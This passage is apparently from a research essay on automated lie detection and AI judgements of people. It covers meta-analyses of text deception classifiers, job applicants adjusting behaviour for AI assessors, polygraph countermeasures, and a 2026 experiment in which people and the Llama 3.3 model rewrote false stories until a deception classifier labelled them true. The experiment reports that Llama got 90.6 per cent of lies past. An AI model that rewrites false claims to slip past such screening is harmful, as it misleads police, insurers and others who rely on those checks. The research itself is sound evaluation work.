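People can't easily change the shape of their face, but *StylisticBias* (2026) found that models also respond to aspects of appearance that can vary while the face stays the same. The study changed one visual attribute at a time in 500 synthetic faces, producing 25,000 images. Mostly the same attributes mattered across models, though larger models reacted less strongly. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) warns that image-editing software can build in assumptions about what criminals look like even when the model does not explicitly label anyone a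 criminal.

Models differ much more in some other judgements of people. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* describes Lerman and Dover's comparison of over 43,000 simulated decisions with those of about a thousand people, in which judgements varied significantly between models. When two models disagree about whether to trust the same person on the same evidence, at least one of them is wrong, even though no one has tried to deceive them.

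### What the 74 per cent covers

Defenders of automated lie detection can reply that the critics have chosen weak examples. Loconte and colleagues pooled the results of 3,653 models from 25 years of research on detectors that use only words. With equal numbers of truths and lies, the average accuracy was 74.4 per cent (uncertainty range 71.2 to 77.4). This is far better than unaided human judgement and slightly better than the roughly 70 per cent reached by experts who score statements by hand. Loconte and colleagues conclude that software is the best method available, partly because it can process many more statements than experts can.

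The margin applies to the average, and individual models varied widely around it. The average is also not evidence in favour of iBorderCtrl or AVATAR, because the review excluded faces, voices and bodily signals. Most of the research it covered was narrow, with 82 per cent of the reports using English and 42 per cent about fake reviews.

The researchers could verify the truth of each statement in only 36 of the 289 reports, for example because they had watched the participant commit a mock crime. In 110, they had told people to lie or tell the truth and assumed that they complied. In another 75, they inferred who was lying from some other sign, which in some cases was only the opinion of human raters. A classifier trained on those opinions learns to reproduce the judgements it is supposed to improve on.

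The table gives Loconte and colleagues' estimates of accuracy by method. These estimates are higher than 74.4 per cent because they reflect the actual mix of truths and lies in the data, which was often unequal.

| Method | Estimated accuracy | Margin of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments in person | 62.0% | 45.4–75.6% |
| Experiments online | 80.5% | 74.3–85.4% |
| Truth verified for each statement | 82.2% | 76.3–86.7% |
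| Truth assumed from instructions | 87.9% | 83.5–90.9% |
| Tested on parts of the same dataset | 81.1% | 76.4–84.7% |
| Tested on a different dataset | 76.4% | 70.7–80.7% |

The fall of about five points on a different dataset is much smaller than we would expect if the critics were right, and it is the best evidence that these classifiers have learned more than the staging. But researchers tested only 24 per cent of the models this way, and a different dataset can still contain the same kind of statement. The figure for in-person experiments is too uncertain to rule out guessing, which is more worrying for the police because these experiments are closer to an interview than a paid online task is. Loconte and colleagues suggest that the online detectors may have done better because they had more examples to learn from, in which case the gap has less to do with the lies.

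More advanced software hasn't helped much. Networks trained specifically on the task did about 3.5 points better than simple statistical models, while large language models did slightly worse than the simple ones. Detectors also did badly when lies were rare or very common. When nine in ten statements belonged to the same class, average accuracy was 83.6 per cent, while naming that class every time would have scored 90.

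The critics' view therefore fits the border systems and judgements from faces much better than text classifiers. Text classifiers detect a real difference between many truths and many lies, but the difference is modest and may be smaller in the cases where the police need it.

### Passing by luck

If a system often misses liars anyway, a report that someone fooled it is weak evidence that their method worked. By its developers' figures, iBorderCtrl would pass about 26 per cent of liars who made no attempt to beat it. If ten liars tried some trick and three got through, the trick might have done nothing. Almost any trick would look effective against the voice analyser that caught only 15 per cent of liars.

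When Pfründer and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite lies so that they would seem true, 53.8 per cent passed the classifier at the first attempt. When they asked it only to paraphrase the lies, without mentioning deception, 35.4 per cent passed. So about two-thirds of the apparent success needed no attempt to deceive. Some of it may not even have needed the rewriting, because the researchers had picked only lies classified with high confidence, and that confidence would tend to drop after any change.

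It is harder to tell what successful human attackers have exploited. Pfründer and colleagues tested only one classifier and say they can't determine whether people changed real signs of lying or happened to exploit the classifier's quirks. If people changed real signs of lying, the same skill might work on other detectors and on human judges, but if they exploited quirks, it might stop working when the police buy a different detector.

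Even if the critics are right that a system is worthless, people may still gain by deceiving it. A visa is worth the same to a liar whether or not the software that helps decide on it works. Suppose a system passes everyone who has some arbitrary feature, which half of liars and half of honest people have. If 100 liars apply, 50 pass by luck. If 40 of the others then learn to copy the feature, 90 pass. The system could never distinguish liars from honest people, but 40 more liars have what they wanted.

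The system is now worse than useless, because the people it passes are more likely to be liars than the people it fails. Before liars copied the feature, one in ten people in each group was a liar. Now the proportion is one in six among those it passes and about one in 46 among those it fails. Honest people could copy the feature too, but they have less reason to think they need to. In Spence's terms, an arbitrary feature is also a bad signal because producing it usually takes a liar no more effort than it takes an honest person.

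To show that people can deceive a particular system, an experiment therefore has to compare liars who try to beat it with similar liars who don't. It also has to include honest people, to check that the system can tell them apart from liars who aren't trying to beat it. The researchers also have to know which statements are true.

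## Whether people know what the machine rewards

The simplest way to game a trust-assessing system is to behave in ways one expects it to reward. This takes no equipment or practice, but it works only if the expectation is right. In the Kenyan experiment, people who couldn't see the formula mostly changed their phone use in the wrong direction. *When algorithms evaluate people*, an article on AI-scored video interviews, points out that employers often keep the criteria opaque and give no feedback, so applicants can't tell what the software rewards either.

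People who don't know what the machine rewards still try to guess. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) collected accounts of AI interviews from applicants and Reddit users. Nine of the applicants and 41 of the Reddit users described deliberately working keywords into their answers. One Reddit user thought that honesty mattered less than finding the right phrases. These accounts don't show whether the tactic works.

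### Looking analytical for the machine

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, studied in detail people's guess that AI gives weight to logic and little to intuition or feeling. They ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants in total. In most, they told some participants that an AI would assess them and others that a human would, then compared how the two groups described themselves.

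In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. They weren't told what the task was, so it couldn't suggest which approach would work better. On a seven-point scale, those who imagined an AI assessor rated their approach as more analytical than the others did (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). The difference in analytical ratings was 0.44 standard deviations ($d = 0.44$). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who imagined an AI would report the more analytical approach about 62 per cent of the time.

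Four variations on this study gave effects between 0.22 and 0.72. Another, with 1,166 people from a sample chosen to resemble the US population, gave 0.30. A few days earlier, Goergen and colleagues had tested these people's knowledge of AI and asked how often they used it. Neither knowledge nor frequency of use made a significant difference to the effect, though it was stronger among younger people.

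The evidence from real applicants is weaker. When Goergen and colleagues advertised for an event planner on a freelancing website, 278 people applied, and those expecting an AI assessor described themselves as slightly more analytical ($d = 0.25$). But the website didn't allow proper random assignment. In a survey of 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment test, those who suspected an algorithm was involved said they had adjusted their behaviour more. The correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in how much people said they had adjusted.

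People also polish their self-descriptions for human assessors. To measure this, Goergen and colleagues asked a third group to describe how they approached tasks, but didn't mention any assessment to them. That group averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human and 5.85 for people facing an AI. The AI average was more than twice as far above the third group's as the human average was. About 390 people faced both kinds of assessor, at least four days apart, and they also described themselves as more analytical to the AI, by about half a point.

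Such a shift could change who gets a job. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6 on this scale, 27 per cent of participants would get in when assessed by an AI but not when assessed by a human. Some of these people would probably have crossed that threshold anyway, because few people answer the same questions identically twice. The calculation also assumes that the employer believes what applicants say about themselves.

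### Changing the guess

Goergen and colleagues tried to change people's belief about AI to see whether it causes the effect. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Those who did well could join a pool of paid research participants, so the answers had consequences. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places, 26 if they take the bottom four, and 18 if neither kind is favoured. The table shows the median total in each group.

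| Experiment | Human assessor | AI assessor | AI assessor, after questioning the belief | AI first, human decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 18 | 16 | – | – |
| Asked why their expectations might be wrong | 20 | 18 | 20 | – |
| Asked why AI might value intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 | – |
| Mixed assessment | 20 | 18 | – | 19 |

People's tendency to present themselves as more analytical to an algorithm disappeared when they wrote down reasons why their expectations about it might be wrong. When they had to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, they presented themselves as even less analytical than people assessed by a human.

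This is good evidence that beliefs affect behaviour, though they may not be the whole explanation. In a preliminary test, asking people to question their expectations closed only a little over half of the gap between what they thought an algorithm valued and what they thought a human valued, yet in the main experiment it closed the whole gap in behaviour. Some participants may have taken the instructions as a hint about which answers the researchers wanted.

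The last row of the table is closer to what many employers do, which is to have AI handle the early stages and a human make the final decision. People still present themselves as more analytical in this case, but the effect is only about half as large. An employer can't eliminate it just by promising that a person will decide.

### Longer captions, less care

Changing a self-description takes little effort, but Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, studied a task that takes more. They paid 208 American online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. They told each worker that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade the captions on whether they were interesting, effortful and accurate. A caption in the top 30 per cent for its photograph earned an extra dollar.

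Whatever they had told the workers, the researchers had both ChatGPT and three graduate students grade every caption, with a maximum of 9 points.

| | Worker expected a human grader | Worker expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
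| Grade from the graduate students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote longer ones, by 0.28 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much captions typically vary), but pasted text nearly twice as often. Their captions were also 0.12 to 0.21 of a standard deviation lower in quality than others of the same length, whether people or ChatGPT graded them.

Almog and colleagues suspect that workers wrote less for a human grader because they thought a human would prefer concise text. If so, the workers were mistaken, because an extra 100 characters went with about 1 more point from the graduate students and half a point from ChatGPT. At that rate, the 22 extra characters that workers wrote for ChatGPT would have added about 0.11 points to its score. Their captions still scored 0.27 points lower with ChatGPT than captions written for a human, so the extra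 length didn't make up for whatever else they did differently.

Pasting doesn't explain the loss of quality either, because the graduate students gave higher grades to captions with pasted text. Pasting probably reflects outside help, often from a language model. The workers may have cared less about impressing a machine. Those who expected a human grader said they would feel happier about a high grade, regardless of what it paid, than those who expected a machine (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale).

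The experiment measured effort, not honesty. Participants didn't have to make false claims, and the researchers didn't forbid outside help. The experiment is relevant to deception mainly because it shows that people may change several things at once when a machine judges them, and that some of these changes can work against others.

### What language models reward

Lerman and Dover's comparison of language models with people partly shows what the machine rewards, at least for general-purpose models. It covered five decisions: rating a manager, lending to someone starting a business, donating to someone setting up a charity, choosing how many days to travel with a guide, and deciding how long to leave children with a babysitter. Each description presented the person as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, and gave their age, gender and religion. The model chose an amount,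 such as the size of the loan, and then filled in a questionnaire about the person's character.

The 43,200 simulated decisions came from running 144 versions of each description 12 times on each of the five models. Each human participant answered the same questions about a single description.

In most cases, both models and people favoured competence and integrity, but the models rated the three parts of trustworthiness more independently. For the babysitter, ratings of competence and benevolence correlated at 0.73 among people and at 0.36 to 0.44 in the models. People who thought the babysitter was good at the job mostly thought she was kind as well, which psychologists call a halo effect. The models' decisions also followed their ratings more closely than people's did. The table shows how much of the variation in decisions a weighted sum of the three ratings and the demographic details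 could explain.

| Decision | Five models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a manager | 68–82% | 62% |
| Babysitter's hours | 56–84% | 21% |
| Days with a guide | 26–53% | 24% |
| Size of loan | 23–64% | 4% |
| Size of donation | 6–26% | under 1% |

This regularity should make a judge easier to predict. If a weighted sum explains a share $R^2$ of the variation, someone who knows the weights can predict decisions with a typical error of

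$$\sqrt{1-R^2}$$

times the error they would make by always guessing the average. For GPT-5 and the babysitter, $R^2$ was 0.84, so knowing the weights would cut the error by about 60 per cent. For people it would cut the error by only 11 per cent. An applicant who has worked out what one model rewards can also pass this on to others who will face the same model, whereas the next applicant to a human recruiter may meet someone with different tastes.

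The comparison probably exaggerates how erratic people are, because each human answer came from a different person, while the models answered the same questions repeatedly. A single recruiter might be as consistent as a model, but the study could not measure this. Lerman and Dover mention this mismatch and also warn that having a model make the decision and rate the person in the same conversation could inflate the link between its decisions and ratings.

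Keeping the traits apart could also make a model harder to deceive. An applicant who seems kind may get credit for honesty from a human judge without giving any evidence of it, but may have to fake each quality separately to deceive a model. The study didn't test attempts to game the model. Researchers wrote the descriptions, nobody had an interest in misleading the model, and it had no particular reason to doubt what it read. A job applicant who writes "I have great integrity" might raise their rating much less.

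The models differed in how closely their loan decisions tracked the borrower's apparent kindness. The correlation between how benevolent the borrower seemed and how much they received was 0.41 for one of Google's models and 0.02 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Stressing one's kindness might therefore help with a lender that uses the first model and do nothing with a lender that uses the second. "Which model you use really matters," Lerman said in Hebrew University's announcement, and an applicant will seldom know which one the lender uses.

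Some of what the models rewarded would surprise most applicants. GPT-5 lent about $23,000 more to a 60-year-old than to a 20-year-old with the same character, and roughly $16,500 more for each extra point of competence on a five-point scale. The human participants showed no clear preference for older borrowers. A young borrower who rewrote an application to seem more analytical would not know that age mattered so much.

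### Faking in interviews and personality tests

Neither the captions nor the simulated loans closely resemble an actual job interview, and the evidence on automated interviews is more mixed. *Do job candidates fake to AI?* found that using an AI interviewer increased applicants' intention to fake. But people who intend to fake may fail or lose their nerve.

In *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (2024), Suen and Hung asked real applicants what they had done in recorded video interviews, comparing three AI interfaces across four experimental conditions. They distinguish honest impression management, such as choosing which real strengths to mention, from the deceptive kind, such as inventing experience. Some interfaces increased one or the other and some reduced it, so AI's effect on faking depends on what the applicant sees on the screen. A later study of AI interviews, which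 Suen co-authored, found that applicants could be more authentic when employers told them more about the process, according to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* This may be because people who understand the process have less need to guess.

Chatbot personality tests might make it harder for applicants to tell which answers employers want. A questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements, and the answer an employer would like is often obvious. In *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) instead used a chatbot that asked open questions, each about one part of a personality trait. For conscientiousness, for example, it asked separately about organisation, productiveness and responsibility. They studied 159 people in Serbia and Montenegro, some of whom were applying for jobs, and matched the applicants with similar professionals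 who weren't.

People's tendency to give answers that make them look good affected the chatbot's scores less than the questionnaire's. However, the chatbot's scores didn't significantly predict real-world outcomes, although with only 159 participants, the study might have missed a modest ability to predict them. The scores may have been harder to fake partly because they measured so little, but those for extraversion and conscientiousness agreed reasonably well with the questionnaire's. Resistance to faking is of little use to an employer until the chatbot also predicts how people will do.

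Applicants who change their whole manner for a machine may greatly overestimate how differently it and a recruiter would rate them. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with over 3,000 job applicants in which both professional recruiters and AI assessed the interviews. *The Unintended Effects of Recruitment Technology*, an earlier account of the experiment, describes the two sets of ratings of recorded interviews as highly correlated, so an answer that impressed a recruiter would usually have scored well with the software too. In the caption experiment, both kinds of grader likewise preferred longer captions.

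### Whether the guesses help

Goergen and colleagues found that people stressed their analytical side regardless of how analytical or intuitive they thought the role was. This could help an applicant if the job calls for analysis and the software doesn't check self-descriptions, but it could easily hurt someone applying for a job that depends on empathy.

A wrong guess about what the machine rewards could hurt people more when the software assesses trustworthiness. In an exploratory part of the study with the no-assessment group, people facing an AI also said they gave less weight to ethical and social considerations than people facing a human did. Yet integrity was one of the strongest influences on the language models' decisions, and benevolence generally influenced the models more than it influenced people. If applicants do the same in a written application, they will leave out some of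 the evidence that such a model would have rewarded. No experiment seems to have combined these two findings, and imagined tasks are very different from loan applications, so the danger is plausible but has not been measured.

Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025), by the same researchers, suggests that applicants present a "potentially more homogeneous version of themselves". The qualifier "potentially" is needed because applicants become more alike only if those who start low raise their scores more than those who start high. If everyone's score rose by 0.43 points, the average difference between no assessment and an AI assessment, the gaps between applicants would stay the same. Some narrowing is likely, because the average is already near 6 on a seven-point scale and the most analytical people have little room to move up.

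Differences in what people guess the machine rewards can change who scores higher, as can differences in their skill at gaming it. Suppose two applicants would naturally score 5.7 and 6.1, and only the first believes that the machine rewards analysis. The extra 0.43 points raise the first applicant's score to 6.13, above the second's. People may also differ in how well they guess. Dukanovic and Krpan cite research in which more intelligent candidates scored lower on questions designed to catch people faking, possibly because they recognised the questions' purpose.

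On this evidence, people's guesses are too crude to deceive a machine reliably. They push many people modestly in the same direction, and whether this helps depends on the job and the software. They probably do more to blur the differences between applicants than to get any particular one accepted. None of these experiments measured whether dishonest people guess better than honest ones. A trust-assessing system could still work despite many wrong guesses if both groups guessed equally badly, but it would be at risk of failing if liars had more reason to find out what it rewards and the means to do so.

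## Whether ordinary people can learn to make lies pass

The oldest evidence that people can learn to beat a lie-detection test comes from the polygraph. In the most common polygraph test, the control-question test, an examiner asks some questions about the crime and others about past misconduct in general, then compares the person's bodily responses to the two kinds. The theory is that innocent people react more strongly to the general questions and guilty people to the ones about the crime. A guilty person could therefore beat the test by raising their response to the general questions, even without staying calm during the others.

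Honts, Raskin and Kircher (1994), in *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests*, recruited 120 people from the general community and had 100 of them commit a staged crime. The other 20 were innocent. The researchers taught 80 of the guilty participants either a physical or a mental countermeasure, something to do during the test to change its result. About half of those 80 passed.

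The 20 guilty people without training show how many liars would have passed anyway, a share that varies a great deal between polygraph experiments. The National Research Council looked at laboratory experiments in which about 10 per cent of honest people failed, and found that the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 per cent. In an experiment at the bottom of that range, a pass rate of one half among trained liars would be little evidence that training helped, because about as many would have passed without it.

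A research assistant coached the trained group, to imitate how a hostile intelligence officer might prepare to infiltrate a government. So people with no special talent can learn a method from someone who understands the test. This doesn't show whether they could work one out themselves, though many try. In *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures on the Physiological Detection of Deception*, Honts, Raskin and colleagues (1988) studied 65 people from four experiments with staged crimes and a cash reward for passing. Of the guilty participants, 60 per cent said they had used some countermeasure of their own.

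If that is typical, many of the liars in other polygraph experiments were also trying to beat the test. The National Research Council reviewed 52 sets of laboratory results, covering 3,099 examinations of people untrained in countermeasures. The median AUC was 0.86, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. The polygraph evidently still worked moderately well despite homemade methods, at least on people with little to lose by failing. But the Council called the overall evidence on polygraphs "scanty and scientifically weak", so this inference is uncertain.

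### Tests of what a person recognises

Some tests look for recognition instead of lying. In a concealed information (or concealed knowledge) test, the examiner might show a suspect several possible murder weapons and look for a stronger response to the real one, which only the culprit should recognize. In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* (1996), researchers gave the polygraph version to 40 people after a staged crime and offered them money for passing. Physical countermeasures made the test less accurate, and mental ones did too, to a lesser extent.

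Countermeasures can also make lie detection by brain scan less accurate. In *Lying in the scanner*, Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2011) used functional magnetic resonance imaging to detect deception in individual participants. Their accuracy was 100 per cent without countermeasures and 33 per cent with them. The researchers, quoted in The Psychologist, said the results apply directly only to their laboratory procedure, but they wanted anyone proposing such a test for real cases to measure its vulnerability to countermeasures first.

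A recent review covers a cheaper method, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner (2025), in *Decoding deception with the P300*, pooled 54 experiments on a response that appears about 300 to 800 milliseconds after someone sees something that matters to them. On average, the response to the item the person was hiding exceeded the response to the other items by 1.59 standard deviations. The review converts such a gap $d$ to an AUC with the formula

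$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. This gives 0.87, which is close to the polygraph's 0.86. The size of the gap depended partly on whether participants were likely to use countermeasures. Knappe and colleagues describe a newer version of the procedure as resistant to countermeasures but not immune, so designers can repair some of the damage once they know how people cause it.

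In all these tests, the person has to carry out the countermeasure while the equipment is recording. Someone who submits a written statement can take their time, try several versions and throw away the bad ones.

### Rewriting a story until the label changes

The most direct test of whether people can get lies past a trained classifier is a 2026 experiment by Pfründer and colleagues. The researchers took recalled and imagined stories from a public collection called Hippocorpus, cut each to roughly 500 characters, and trained a classifier on nine-tenths of them to tell the two kinds apart. Its AUC on the rest was 0.86.

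The researchers then kept only the stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80 per cent confidence. They recruited 330 people online for £9 an hour and gave each person one of these stories and up to ten attempts to reverse its label. Those given an invented story tried to make it look true, and the rest tried to make a true story look invented. After every attempt, the screen showed the new label, the classifier's confidence in it and the results of earlier attempts. The task ended as soon as the label changed. Rewrites had to keep the meaning, read naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length.

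The researchers gave Llama 3.3, an openly available language model from Meta, the same task, instructions and feedback. They chose it over two other open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, because it was the most effective of the three, so its results don't represent language models in general.

The researchers dropped 37 people who failed attention checks and 52 attempts by Llama that included an overly short rewrite. Another 349 people then rated how realistically each story followed from a summary of the original. Llama's rewrites scored as well as the originals, but people's scored lower, so the researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites. This left 223 attempts by people and 278 by Llama.

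| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that came to look false | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| AUC after the attacks | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Average attempts to reach the best version of a lie | 4.2 | 2.4 |

About half of the people who tried to get a lie past the classifier succeeded, usually in less than half an hour and without any training. The paper's figures imply that about 130 people tried, so the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 44 to 61 per cent.

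### Why the AUC fell less when more lies passed

Llama got far more lies past the classifier than people did, yet its AUC was higher after Llama's attacks. This can happen because AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks truths against lies, not on the threshold used to separate them.

On average, Llama made the classifier 59 points less confident that a lie was a lie, but only 9 points less confident that a truth was true. People made it 39 points less confident about lies and 34 points less confident about truths. The table shows what these shifts would do if the classifier started out 90 per cent confident about every story. Each score is the estimated probability that a story is true, so a story passes if it scores above 50.

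| | Average lie | Average truth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| After people's attacks | 49 | 56 | 7 |
| After Llama's attacks | 69 | 81 | 12 |

Llama's average lie passes comfortably but still scores below its average truth. People raised the scores of their lies less, but they also lowered the scores of their truths almost to the same level, so the two became harder to tell apart. Individual scores vary around these averages, and the AUC also depends on that variation.

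For a police force worried about false reports, the share of lies that pass is more useful than the AUC. Real victims have no reason to rewrite a true report so that it looks invented, so much of the drop in AUC that people caused would not occur in practice.

In other ways, both AUCs make the classifier look better than it was. An attack ended once a lie scored above 50, so the final scores don't show how high people or Llama could have pushed them. A police force that raised its threshold to 80 might catch many of these rewrites, but liars facing that threshold would presumably keep revising. The AUC of 0.86 is also the wrong baseline, because it covers all the test stories. In the stories chosen for attack, every truth scored at least 80 and every lie at most 20, so their AUC before the attacks was 1.

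### What people and the model changed

To find out how the rewrites differed from the originals, Pfründer and colleagues measured 30 features of the wording, most of them drawn from psychological theories of lying. According to one of these theories, reality monitoring, real memories contain more perceptual and contextual detail than invented events, which carry more traces of thinking. The researchers' reality monitoring score adds the percentages of words about perception, context and emotion, then subtracts the percentage about thinking.

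| Average change | People: lie made to look true | People: truth made to look false | Llama: lie made to look true | Llama: truth made to look false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking words per 100 words | −0.9 | +1.9 | −1.4 | −2.3 |
| Reality-monitoring score | +0.8 | −3.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| School grade needed to read the text | +4.0 | +2.0 | +7.1 | +9.0 |
| Number of sentences | −3.6 | −0.8 | −4.9 | −3.6 |

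People changed the first two measures in opposite directions depending on whether they wanted a story to look true or false, as the theory implies they should. Llama changed them in the same direction for both goals, and mostly made larger changes than people did. It wrote longer, more complicated sentences in either case.

The researchers conclude that people have a working knowledge of what lies look like, even though they usually name the wrong signs when asked. This is plausible, but selection could also explain the results, because the measurements come from each person's best attempt, as scored by the classifier. If the classifier gives higher scores to a certain kind of detail, even someone who changed words at random would tend to end up with more of it in their best version. Llama's results are some evidence against this explanation, because the same classifier selected Llama's best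 versions, and its truths still kept the marks of truth. A better test would compare people's first attempts, written before they had seen any feedback on their own writing.

People's descriptions of their methods are consistent with some having understood the task better than others. Of the 49 people whose main strategy was changing details, 36 succeeded, compared with 34 of the 82 who described only general rephrasing. These figures combine both directions of attack, and people described their methods after learning whether they had succeeded.

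### Truth by default

Llama's lopsided results need a different explanation. Pfründer and colleagues draw on truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014. It holds that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. A liar then only has to remove the triggers to be believed, but anyone trying to make a true story unbelievable has to add triggers strong enough to overcome people's tendency to believe. The researchers suggest that a classifier trained to find signs of lying works similarly, calling a story true when those signs are absent. Rewriting a whole story can remove many of these signs at once.

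The theory fits Llama's results but not the rest of the experiment. If lies were generally easier to disguise, people should have found them easier too, but they succeeded about equally often at making lies look true and truths look false. The classifier also wasn't biased towards rating stories as true when nobody was trying to fool it. On the ordinary test stories, it mistook 27 per cent of the truths for lies and only 17 per cent of the lies for truths.

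A simpler possibility is that Llama's normal writing happens to resemble what the classifier learned to label as true. When the researchers asked Llama only to paraphrase the lies, 35.4 per cent passed, which fits this explanation. On Llama's first deliberate attempt to make them pass, 53.8 per cent did. The classifier's confidence shifted by an average of 32 points for plain paraphrasing and 45 for the deliberate attempt. Truths almost never changed label under either instruction.

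Some of the 32 points may reflect the choice of stories with extreme scores. But that would affect truths as well as lies, and the truths fell by only about one point, so style probably explains much of the change. The extra 18 percentage points in the success rate show that Llama also did something useful in response to the instruction.

Pfründer and colleagues also hypothesize that Llama doesn't represent the signs of lying well enough to add them. This might be because its developers trained it to be helpful and honest, and honesty in such training usually means getting facts right. The experiment doesn't test this. All three models the researchers tried shifted lies more than truths, but the imbalance varied widely. Qwen 3 shifted lies by 35 points and truths by 17, a much smaller imbalance than Llama's.

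The human participants were not asked for a plain paraphrase. Some of the lies that got past the classifier might have passed if people had just retold the story in their own words, so we can't attribute all of the 52.7 per cent to skill at deceiving.

Llama's rewrites were also easier to identify as rewrites than people's were. Using the 30 features of wording, simple classifiers could tell rewritten stories from originals about 80 per cent of the time overall, 70 to 77 per cent of the time for people's rewrites alone, and 99 to 100 per cent for Llama's. A police force could therefore try to detect the rewriting instead of the lie, but this check would also flag an honest person who asked a language model for help because they weren't a confident writer.

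### The same contest over film reviews

In an earlier experiment, people had a target they understood better. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had 43 online workers try to fool a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 93.8 per cent accuracy. As in the later experiment, the workers saw how each change affected the classifier's prediction. They could also see which words influenced the prediction most.

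The success rate depended heavily on how much freedom the workers had. When they wrote misleading reviews from scratch, 80 per cent of the reviews fooled the classifier. When they could replace any words in an existing review, even if the result made no sense, the rate was 86 per cent. It fell to 48.8 per cent when the replacements had to preserve the meaning and grammar.

Independent readers thought that only 58 per cent of the reviews that fooled the classifier still expressed the original opinion. Multiplying this by the share of attempts that fooled the classifier suggests that people produced a valid attack, one that did both, only about 28 per cent of the time. For four attacking programs, between 82 and 93 per cent of successes kept the original opinion, and the best program produced a valid attack about 92 per cent of the time. Pfründer and colleagues summarise the study as showing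 that people and programs were about equally effective once the rules were enforced. That summary fairly describes how natural the valid reviews sounded, but not how often people and programs produced them.

People's valid successes, however, took an average of only 11 queries to the classifier, while one program needed about 141,000. This matters for anyone attacking a system that limits the number of attempts. Expertise in the technology didn't seem to help, since academic researchers who worked on language software did worse than the online workers when they had to preserve the meaning.

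Although people know less about the signs of lying than about words of praise or disappointment, about half succeeded in each experiment under the stricter rules. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, because people attacking the lie detector could rewrite whole sentences, while the film-review workers could only swap words. Still, the similar results suggest that not knowing the cues matters less when people can see how each change affects the machine's assessment. The 80 per cent success rate for reviews written from scratch is also a warning, because real liars usually make up their own story and don't have to preserve someone else's.

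### Whether anyone learned anything

The kind of learning that would worry the police is getting better at slipping new lies past a classifier, and neither experiment measured it. In the 2026 experiment, each person attacked a single story and stopped as soon as they succeeded, so nobody could use what they had discovered on another one. The film-review workers each attacked four reviews under the strict rules, but the published results don't compare their later reviews with their earlier ones.

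Changes within a single text are weak evidence of learning. Among the human attacks that succeeded in 2026, the classifier's confidence fell steadily from one attempt to the next, but a successful attack must lower confidence at some point, and the average leaves out everyone who failed. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) reanalysed the film-review attacks and found that the largest gains came early and that changes after about the sixth achieved much less. If people were learning how the classifier responds, later changes might be expected to achieve more, though people may also have been running out of suitable words to change.

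The polygraph experiments are better evidence on this point. People learned a method in advance, then used it in an examination without seeing how they were doing. In a similar experiment with a text classifier, one group would practise on several stories with feedback, then write new lies that they could submit only once. A second group would write the lies without practising. Testing the same lies on another classifier would show whether the practice group had learned something about lying or only about the first classifier.

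There is reason to suspect the latter. Pfründer and colleagues also tried their classifier on four other collections of truths and lies, where guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. It was 57 per cent accurate on hotel reviews, 51 per cent on opinions, 56 per cent on people's stated intentions and 59 per cent on transcripts from real trials. The differences between true and false accounts in Hippocorpus mostly don't apply elsewhere, so someone who had learned to fool this classifier might have no advantage against a detector trained on police reports.

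The experiment's other limits made the task harder in some ways and easier in others. It used only confidently labelled stories, so each lie started far from passing, which made the task harder than it would be with borderline lies. This also excluded lies that would have passed unchanged. Having ten attempts with feedback made the task much easier than filing a single report, and the people who succeeded needed 3.3 attempts on average.

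The success rate also depends on how the 70 discarded rewrites are counted. Across both directions of attack, 117 of the remaining 223 human attacks succeeded, or 52 per cent. If all the discarded rewrites count as failures because they changed the story too much, the rate falls to 40 per cent. If they had all fooled the classifier, and the police would have accepted the changed stories, the rate would be 64 per cent. The true rate for someone making a false claim is probably between 40 and 64 per cent, before allowing for the number of attempts.

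Nobody in the experiment had much at stake. Someone hoping for an insurance payment might work harder on a statement than a volunteer paid £9 an hour, or might be too anxious to write well. The National Research Council found the same uncertainty about the polygraph. In theory, higher stakes could make the test either more or less accurate, and the available data didn't show which.

For written statements, though, a liar may not need to learn much. Llama got more than half of the confidently flagged lies past the classifier on its first attempt, before receiving any feedback. About a third got through with a plain paraphrase, which Llama wrote without knowing how the classifier had labelled the original. A polygraph examinee has to carry out countermeasures in person, whereas anyone who can paste a story into a language model could have it rewritten. The rewrites may not succeed as often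 against another detector.

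## Whether keeping the criteria secret protects the judge

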